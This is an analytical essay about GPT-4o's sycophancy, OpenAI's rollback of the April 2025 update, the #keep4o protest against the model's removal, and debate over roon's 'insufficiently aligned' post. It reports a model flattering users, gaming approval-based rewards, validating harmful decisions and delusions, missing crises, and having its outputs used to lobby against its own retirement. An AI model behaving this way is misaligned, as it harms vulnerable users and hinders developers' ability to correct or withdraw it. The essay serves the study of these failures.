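# Roon's "insufficiently aligned" post about GPT-4o and the #keep4o protest

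## How GPT-4o came to flatter its users, May 2024 to July 2025

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that learns from text how to write text. The American company OpenAI released it in May 2024, and for most people it was the model behind the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by late April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Some came to value GPT-4o as a companion and fought its removal under the hashtag #keep4o.

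Roon is the pseudonym of a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts on X as @tszzl and comments publicly on how the company's models work. According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, roon has explained that a model's personality can shift with every training run, even on the same data, because training involves random steps. In a since-deleted post from November 2025, roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped for its death. Whether that description is fair depends on what "aligned" means and on what OpenAI did to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025.

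### Aligned with what?

Alignment is how far an AI system does what it should, and people disagree about what that is. A chatbot could be considered aligned if it gives users the answers they want, or if it serves their longer-term interests, in which case an unwelcome answer may be the right one. It could also be considered aligned if it follows the rules set by the company that trains it.

These standards often agree. Someone who asks for a working spreadsheet formula wants one and benefits from it, and no developer objects. The standards conflict when a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what pleases them even when it is false or against their interests. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes a Stanford paper that classes sycophancy as a "form of misalignment". If someone hoping for praise shows a sycophantic model a bad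 business plan, the model praises it, and the person may then lose money on the plan.

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The list of default behaviours in *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) has no entry on flattery. The February 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". On factual questions, the substance of an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. On matters of taste, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about a hotel room and a McRib. A reply that only admires the poem counts as a violation because it fails to mention that the poem does not follow the 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

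The Model Spec also borrows from the other two standards. In the February edition, OpenAI instructs the model to point out briefly when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, which it should assume include learning and truth-seeking, and then to respect the user's decision. The sycophancy rule is a default that users can override, but only explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults should not "quietly drift based on vibes". The model may therefore give only praise to a user who openly asks for it, but it breaks the rule if it drifts into praise because praise earns good ratings.

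In February 2025, OpenAI's rules still allowed the model to tell the "white lies" that make for good conversation, within limits. For example, it should not assure a man who cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids white lies and adds a section on real-world ties, which rules out any relationship with the user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people.

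How well a model meets each standard depends partly on what a company can measure. Users' wishes are easy to measure, because a company can count clicks and return visits. OpenAI now also has a test of whether models follow its rules, the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) ran several models on 596 short prompts and had another model grade the replies. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, compared with 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, two versions of its successor. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they count trivial and serious lapses equally.

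Interests are the hardest to measure. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to do so in autumn 2024, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used it daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and it may arise because lonely people talk to a chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and that for months OpenAI did not act on the researchers' idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions.

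### How ratings became rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems on the April update, describes how the company trains a new version of a model. OpenAI starts with a base model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with other prompts.

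The score is called the reward signal, and training pushes the model to raise it. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI's choice and weighting of these signals shapes how the trained model behaves.

People cannot rate every response in a process of this size, so developers usually train a second model, a reward model, to predict the ratings. The reward model normally learns from pairs of responses in which a person has chosen the better one, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. ChatGPT also collects cruder ratings through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those clicks from single answers, which is unusual but feasible, and that this model "likely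 proved too easy to over-optimize against". Over-optimisation means that the score keeps rising after the quality it was meant to measure has stopped improving.

Thumbs ratings favour flattery because a thumbs-up is harder to interpret than a thumbs-down, which usually means that something went wrong. The person who clicks thumbs-up also asked the question, often about their own poem, plan or quarrel, and has no outside view of the answer. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person does both the prompting and the rating.

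The update of 25 April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the combined changes had made its main reward signal count for less, and that this signal had until then limited the flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In a shorter post-mortem at the end of April, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of its training. The new element in April was therefore probably the separate signal and its weight, more than the data.

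An invented example shows how a weight can do this. Suppose the old reward scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs reward scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that thumbs carry, with the old reward carrying the rest. Then:

- frank answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

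The flattering answer scores higher once 0.6*w* exceeds 0.2, or when thumbs ratings carry more than a third of the weight. At a quarter of the weight, the frank answer still leads by 0.725 to 0.675. At half, the flattering answer leads by 0.75 to 0.65. The old reward is unchanged and still favours the frank answer, but it no longer determines which answer ranks higher. Since training favours whichever answer scores higher, a moderate change in weight can make it favour the flattering answer instead of the frank one. OpenAI's post-mortems do not give the real weights.

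### Three tests and a decision

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The one that stood out was called HH internally, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Results generally looked good on the offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before any customer sees it. These tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

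In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. These results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the tests' measures included thumbs ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model to win those ratings, so a good score on them mostly confirmed that the training had worked.

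That left the "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk with a model at length and judge how it behaves. OpenAI wrote that some of these testers found the model "slightly off", that some were more worried about its tone and style, and that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during the hands-on testing. In the Times account, however, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off and was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat service, to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts can be literally true if the discussion happened outside the formal test. But if the Times's sources are right, people at OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a problem before the release.

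OpenAI then released HH despite a bad feeling about the model, because its numbers were good and because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". A week later, OpenAI called this the wrong decision.

Lambert writes that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought the flattery was intentional. He disagrees and sees a training and evaluation error, saying that the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies do not have user retention "remotely on their radar". He may well be right about the trainers, but his argument is less convincing about the release. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by April the rate at which people returned to the chatbot had become an important measure for the company. The people who picked HH could have chosen a flattering model without meaning to, because they were looking at a measure that flattery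 raises.

### The rollback and the version it restored

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users disagreed within hours. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes ChatGPT praising people who wrote that they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later listed worse faults than flattery, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

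Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the old and new texts, which Goldman quotes. The old one included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A new prompt could only reduce the flattery, because the update had changed the model itself. On Monday OpenAI began returning all of ChatGPT to an earlier GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports the literal divinity of any human.

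*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, uses the April update as an example of a model departing from those rules, in this case OpenAI's Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman it was concerning that the company had released a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He also doubted that a rule would fix the problem, because training against sycophancy may only teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

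OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as having "more balanced responses", and in that sense it regarded the model at the centre of the later dispute as corrected. But the restored version, called GG internally, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said on X made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have meant giving up gains in mathematics, science and coding.

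The trouble began before HH. In March, a month before its release, Altman and other executives were receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Conversations of this kind continued through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, some of which have led to lawsuits, but its count does not distinguish between versions of the model. HH was in general use for about four days and had been gone for more than three months when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, so the version that users demanded back was not HH.

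## The first removal of GPT-4o and the start of #keep4o, August to October 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Its release notes, quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), listed eight outgoing models. When users reopened a GPT-4o conversation, GPT-5 answered. OpenAI gave no notice period, and each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

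Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge in an interview that OpenAI removed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT simpler (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by then, and most only ever used the default model. Turley said average users found it overwhelming to work out which model to use for what, so GPT-5 came with an "autoswitcher" that chose among its versions for them. The week before the launch, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", but Turley did not give this as a reason for removing it.

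### Removed on Thursday, back by Sunday

Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how some people had lost a way of working and others something more personal. One user wrote in a post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Willison quotes a commenter who relied on it for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some subscribers said they had cancelled. The autoswitcher also broke for part of launch day, which Sam Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

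Users probably missed GPT-4o's flattery, among other things. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes much of the reaction on Reddit to GPT-5's less warm and encouraging tone. He also reports an informal test by Wyatt Walls, who gave several models a bogus proof of a famous mathematical conjecture and asked each one five times to score it out of ten. GPT-4o's average score was 6.5 and GPT-5's was 4.7, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2. A single fake proof is weak evidence, but the results suggest that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and still fairly sycophantic.

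Accounts of how fast OpenAI reversed itself range from 24 to 72 hours because they time different events. Altman's dated statements settle most of it:

- **Friday 8 August:** During a question-and-answer session on Reddit, shortly before noon Pacific time, Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and promised to bring the model back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Futurism's *Selling Shovels* times this at just over 24 hours after the GPT-5 announcement.
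- **Sunday 10 August:** A user on X asked about GPT-4o, and Altman replied "It's back!" and pointed to a setting called "show legacy models". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Brings Back Fan-Favorite GPT-4o After a Massive User Revolt* counts 72 hours to this point.
- **Tuesday 12 August:** Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the main menu by default for everyone on a paid plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists the plans, which did not include the free one.

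After about a day, OpenAI therefore promised to bring GPT-4o back, and it had done so by the third day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) puts the return at 48 hours. That could be right if the setting appeared on the Saturday, but none of these statements shows that it did.

OpenAI never promised to keep GPT-4o permanently. On the Friday, Altman also wrote on X that the company would watch usage while deciding how long to offer older models (Willison reproduced the post that day). On the Tuesday he added, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Turley told The Verge that "not continuing to offer 4o, at least in the interim, was a miss" and committed to giving people a "heads up on when and how" any retirement would happen. Neither man said how many days' notice users would get. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it said it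 had restored the model partly because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative ideation elsewhere. That explanation fits Turley's "in the interim" better than it fits the permanent return many users had understood.

### Altman on attachment, roon on the messages

In the days after the launch, Altman wrote a long post on X about the protest, which Kellogg reproduces in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*. He called it his current thinking and not an official position. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake. He thought most users could tell fiction from reality but a small percentage could not. He worried most about subtler cases, in which a user might feel better after each conversation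 while being "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)", or might want to use ChatGPT less and feel unable to.

This standard is based on users' interests, though Altman left it to users to say what those interests were. He was optimistic about measuring it, partly because ChatGPT can ask people how they are doing with their goals. But a person who wrongly believes that the chatbot is helping them will say so when it asks. Many protesters said that GPT-4o had improved their lives, and some were surely right, but for the same reason their posts alone cannot show which ones.

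Roon responded to Altman's post with two of his own. In one he wrote that "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me", and that before OpenAI tried to remove the model he had not appreciated the scale of the "strange things going on". The long tail is the rare and unusual conversations, which are numerous when a product has hundreds of millions of users. In the other he described getting "quite a few DMs asking you to bring back 4o", many of them "clearly written by 4o", and said that this "starts to get a bit hair raising". He wrote his "insufficiently aligned" post in November.

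Roon did not explain why the direct messages unnerved him, but the most likely reason is that users were sending OpenAI the model's own output as an argument against removing it. Developers need to be able to withdraw faulty models, and user demand can stop them. This is a problem even if GPT-4o had no intention of surviving. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval, its approval-seeking replies helped make people fond of it, and some of them then used it to plead for its return. A model that flattered users less would have had fewer defenders, so this flaw could make GPT-4o harder to withdraw.

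Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) takes this worry further. Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, whose owners had begun posting for a chatbot persona, and found that most of the cases had started with GPT-4o. Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had found a tactic as effective as a user campaign by luck, but later became less sure. Either way, Lopez writes, "future models will know it works", presumably because developers train models on internet text, which now includes the story of #keep4o. Neither of roon's two posts goes this far.

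A more ordinary explanation is that people who use a chatbot for most of their writing also used it to write to OpenAI, which would not make their messages less sincere. Roon could also have been wrong about who wrote the messages. He seems to have judged by their style, and the X user @yacineMTB replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o had not written them. On that reading, people had talked to the model for so long that they had begun to write like it. GPT-4o could have written them, since it was still available through the API and OpenAI rolled out GPT-5 gradually. Roon did not publish the messages or say how many there were.

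### What 1,482 posts show

Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied the protesters' public posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Lai collected the English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August and excluded advertisements, duplicates and posts without words, which left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all of them, developed ten codes for what people said about the model, and checked every post for each code. A post could have several codes, and a code counted only if both researchers had assigned it.

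Lai found instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on GPT-4o as a tool for work and other tasks, in 192 posts (13%), and relational attachment, meaning that people valued the model as a companion or friend, in 402 (27%). Each total includes the 93 posts (6%) that showed both. One user called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business" and described its sudden loss as a huge blow. Another, who had a companion named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

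The figure of 192 posts for work is less reliable than it looks. Only 55 posts had the code for productivity. Most of the 192 seem to come from a code called "personal relevance", which 143 posts had and which covers feeling valued, confident and understood. That sounds closer to attachment than to work. The two researchers also agreed poorly on this code, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure of 402 for attachment may be too low, because the researchers marked 489 posts as treating the model as more than a tool. Attachment therefore probably outweighed dependence for work in these posts by more than the two to one that the main figures suggest.

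Lai argues that neither kind of dependence explains why people turned to collective protest, and that the missing factor is loss of choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. To test the idea, Lai used lists of phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice. "Suddenly changed" scored 1, "can't choose" scored 2 and "forced" scored 3. Lai used two other lists to identify rights-based protest, with words such as "rights", "democracy" and "consent", and relational protest, with words such as "grief", "friend" and "soul".

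Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. The risk ratio in the table is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Posts compared | Share with rights-based protest | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of lost choice (1–3) against none (0) | 27.7% against 14.9% | 1.85 |
| Explicit or coercive wording (2–3) against the rest (0–1) | 30.6% against 14.9% | 2.05 |
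| Coercive wording only (3) against low scores (0–1) | 51.6% against 14.9% | about 3.5 |

People who wrote that OpenAI had forced the change on them tended to demand rights. Relational protest, such as expressions of grief, was only slightly more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

In its press release, the #keep4o movement quotes shares of 14.9% and 51.6% next to a risk ratio of 1.85. The ratio does not follow from those shares, because it comes from the first row of the table and the 51.6% comes from the last. The 51.6% is only 16 of 31 posts, and Lai treats it as suggestive. Among the 41 posts that scored 2, the share was 14.6%, no higher than the baseline. The movement also says that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai's data cannot support that claim, because everyone in the sample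 had already posted under the hashtag.

Lai's phrase list for lost choice found only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw it, so most of those posts ended up in the comparison group. The paper's accuracy figures imply that readers saw at least a mild loss of choice in about 45% of all posts, which would make it a more common complaint than either work or companionship. Lai says the lists for lost choice and for rights were kept separate, but "removed without consent" is an example of the highest score for lost choice and "consent" is an example of rights-based language. If one phrase could count toward both, the overlap produces part of the association. Lai's conclusion calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst", but even without that overlap, an association between words in the same post would not show that losing the choice caused the protest.

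A sample of public posts also cannot show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. The 381 accounts chose to post, in English, on one platform, in the first nine days, and the ten most active wrote 28% of the posts. Lai notes that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage. The study kept posts from automated accounts and did not test whether a chatbot had drafted the text, so it cannot settle roon's suspicion. It also cannot show whether attachment left users better or worse off. It does establish that the public campaign was about more than companionship, and that many of its members objected to how OpenAI had made the decision.

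### Safety routing and the October statements

Users raised the same objection in September, when those who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. In a statement that Willison quoted on 28 September, Turley then explained that OpenAI had begun testing safety routing. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT could pass a message to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects. Routing happened message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

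To people who valued GPT-4o as a companion, the routing undid much of what they had won in August. They could still select the model, but the emotional conversations they wanted it for were the most likely to be sent to another one. Altman had promised in August to make it clearer which model was answering, but users now had to ask. The #keep4o movement called the practice a hijack and said the router reacted to any personal language, not only to signs of distress. In the movement's own survey of 604 people, 79% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said routing had made it harder or impossible to use. The survey probably overstates how widespread the problem was, because the campaign surveyed its own community, but it shows that some users felt routing as a real loss.

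Turley said the goal was always to give answers "aligned with our Model Spec", which suggests that the company did not trust GPT-4o to follow it in sensitive conversations. But this is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular, because he described the system as switching away from the default model, which by then was GPT-5.

Altman softened the company's position in October, according to the movement's press release, which is hostile to OpenAI but gives dates and a timestamp. On 14 October he conceded that OpenAI had made the restrictions too tight out of caution over mental health, and said it would be able to relax them in most cases. He also announced a mode for adults, due in December. During a livestream that the movement dates to 29 October, he said that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". A user asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting, and he answered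 "Yes".

The first of these remarks, "no plans", described only the company's intentions at the time, so the movement goes too far in calling it a vow. Altman could still make plans later, provided he gave the plenty of notice he had promised in August. The "Yes" was a commitment, but it had no date. A subscriber who heard both could reasonably have expected to keep GPT-4o for some time and to use it without interference.

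## Roon's post of November 2025 and whether its claim holds

About a week after Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, roon wrote on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." This wording comes from the #keep4o movement, whose press release dates the post to 6 November 2025, lists it as deleted and points to a copy on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTcomplaints. The Decoder also reports that roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and wished for its "death", and that the post was deleted. Roon therefore almost certainly wrote something very close to the quoted sentence, but only the movement gives the date.

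The movement is also the only source for what prompted the post. It says roon "targeted a user in clear emotional distress", but it does not quote the message he was answering, and The Decoder mentions no other user. Without that message, it is unclear whether roon knew the user was in distress or thought he was arguing with a campaigner.

The post reached people who were already angry. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November and invited questions about it on Reddit. The Decoder reports that the thread drew over 1,300 downvotes and more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical, and that staff answered only a few.

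Roon deleted the post, but that doesn't mean he retracted its claim, and his next known remark on the campaign was no softer. According to the movement, on 8 February 2026 he posted a parody of the Sermon on the Mount in which a heckler begs to "Keep 4o". When a peer warned him against provoking the campaign, he replied, "Just love kicking the hornets nest so much." The movement reads this as pleasure in mocking people in distress. The reply shows only that he enjoyed provoking the campaign and has no bearing on whether he was right about the model.

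### A judgement and a wish

Roon called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and hoped it would die. Evidence can support or undermine the first claim, but even if it is true, ending the model needs a further argument, because a developer can also retrain a faulty model, restrict it or warn people about it. Readers also understood "dies" differently. Engineers talk casually of killing programs, while some of GPT-4o's users were already grieving for a companion.

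"Insufficiently" implies a threshold, but roon did not say what it was. A model could be aligned enough to draft emails but not to talk every night with a lonely person.

GPT-4o also changed over time. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update six months before the post, and since September it had been sending some sensitive messages to other models. Adele Lopez notes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that many people suspected the version that returned in August was less "potent". The worst evidence against GPT-4o comes from the spring and summer of 2025, so it counts only partly against the model that roon wanted gone in November.

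### The evidence of harm

The essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* makes roon's case at greater length. It lists GPT-4o as the first of three failures in how OpenAI trains its models to behave and traces the model's sycophancy to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It adds that even after the rollback GPT-4o "appears to have been a major driver" of delusions and suicides among users. OpenAI's own post-mortems largely support the explanation about ratings. The claim about harm after the rollback is harder to establish because it rests on individual cases.

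Some of those cases are in court. On 6 November, the day the movement gives for roon's post, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reports that the claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. They also allege that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, even people with no earlier mental health problems. Roon may have had the suits in mind, but his post does not mention them.

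Other families had sued before, and more plaintiffs followed:

- **August 2025:** The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *LLMs and mental health*, quote their demand that the company guarantee ChatGPT's safety or "pull GPT-4o from the market today".
- **December 2025:** A suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut alleged that a mentally unstable man had encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", after GPT-4o's release. OpenAI was then still fighting the seven November suits, according to Fortune (2025).
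- **April 2026:** A woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes the complaint.
- **2026:** Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, according to a Wall Street Journal report listed in the AI Incident Database. That suit concerns the safety of chatbots more broadly.

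These are allegations, and ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* discusses a ruling that holds an AI company directly liable only as a possibility. Causation will also be hard for the plaintiffs to prove, because some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a breakdown whatever model they used.

Roon's judgement needs less proof than the lawsuits do, because it concerns how GPT-4o behaved, while a court must decide whether the model caused a death. If GPT-4o encouraged a delusion, it behaved badly even if the user came to no harm. OpenAI acknowledged before GPT-5's launch that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion. It remains uncertain how often this happened, and how much less often it happens with other models.

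### What the protest is evidence of

Roon had been unnerved in August by messages he thought GPT-4o had written in its own defence. Lopez offers the fullest argument that the model influenced its defenders. Lopez describes a pattern in which a user reports having "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT, posts its manifestos on Reddit, and then shares prompts meant to call up similar personas for other people. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. That timing fits OpenAI's 27 March update better than the notorious one a month later.

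Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Lopez thinks most of the cases fit this description, but also calls many of them "rather benign" and describes a range "from preventing suicide to causing suicide". The people most at risk seemed to be heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and people drawn to mysticism.

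GPT-4o started most of these cases, but Lopez estimates elsewhere in the essay that it handled 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have started most of them even if every model were equally likely to do so. Two other observations are stronger evidence. Other models usually needed a special prompt before they produced such a persona, while GPT-4o seemed to produce one without it. And from August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, many of the affected users began to return to their old interests. Lopez gathered the cases by hand and gives no counts, so both observations need a proper study.

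One reader objected in the comments that Lopez had hardly considered what these users believed. Someone who thinks they have found a conscious being in trouble will naturally try to help it, which the reader called "misguided altruism". Lopez replied that a persona can be parasitic even when its host is willing, and that the personas had inflated users' sense of their own importance. The reader is probably right about many people's motives, but that does not excuse the model's behavior if its replies gave them the false belief.

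Lopez's cases may also be of little use for understanding #keep4o. Romantic or sexual roleplay did not seem to make a user more likely to develop the pattern, which suggests that people with AI companions are largely a different group from the people in those cases. Lai's study of the August posts found many complaints about the loss of choice, and a person can object to that without having been helped or manipulated.

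Bayes' rule shows how little the protest can settle alone. For any protester, the odds that GPT-4o manipulated them, as against having helped them, are:

odds after seeing the protest = odds before × P(protest if manipulated) / P(protest if helped)

If manipulated users protest 40% of the time and helped users 30% of the time, the fraction is 4/3. Odds of one to four that a protesting user was manipulated then become one to three, which raises the probability from 20% to 25%. These figures are invented, but the real fraction is probably also close to one, because people defend both what has helped them and what has flattered them. Following users before and after the removal, and measuring how they were doing without asking the chatbot, would provide better evidence.

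### A clinical comparison

Michael and Anastasia Keeman ran the most direct test of what changed between the models. Their paper, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each. Eight concerned mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and six involved an AI companion.

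Every model received the same messages and the same short system prompt, which told it it was not a therapist and should "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". Each model went through each conversation five times, which gave 70 conversations per model and 2,100 replies in all. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, taking the earlier messages into account. The total score weights crisis detection at 30%, advice safety at 20%, empathy and reliability at 15% each, and the other two measures at 10% each.

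| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

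The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the models really performed alike. At the usual threshold of 0.05, GPT-4o was worse than the newer models at noticing a crisis and better at avoiding unsafe advice. The three models did not differ clearly in empathy.

Some conversations showed much larger gaps than the averages. In one with a distressed 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. With a lonely retiree who was coming to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o fell from 10 in its first reply to 4 in its eighth, while GPT-5-mini stayed near 10. GPT-4o did better on panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

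These results support roon's claim in one respect and weaken it in another. A model that overlooks a teenager in danger is failing that user, whatever the user thinks of the conversation. But GPT-4o was the most cautious of the three with advice. When a user tried to manipulate it, it kept a perfect score for boundaries through the first six replies, although its advice got worse. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini scores 0.79 points higher on crisis detection and 0.42 lower on advice safety. On those two measures alone, GPT-5-mini comes out ahead unless a point of advice safety counts for almost twice as much as a point of crisis detection.

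The study is weaker evidence against the protesters than its title suggests. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for differences to appear. The definition of empathy includes validation, so a reply that validates too readily might not score any lower. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's occasional brilliant replies because its scores varied more. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and it didn't attract a similar following. They attribute its lack of a following to the fact that it was aimed at developers.

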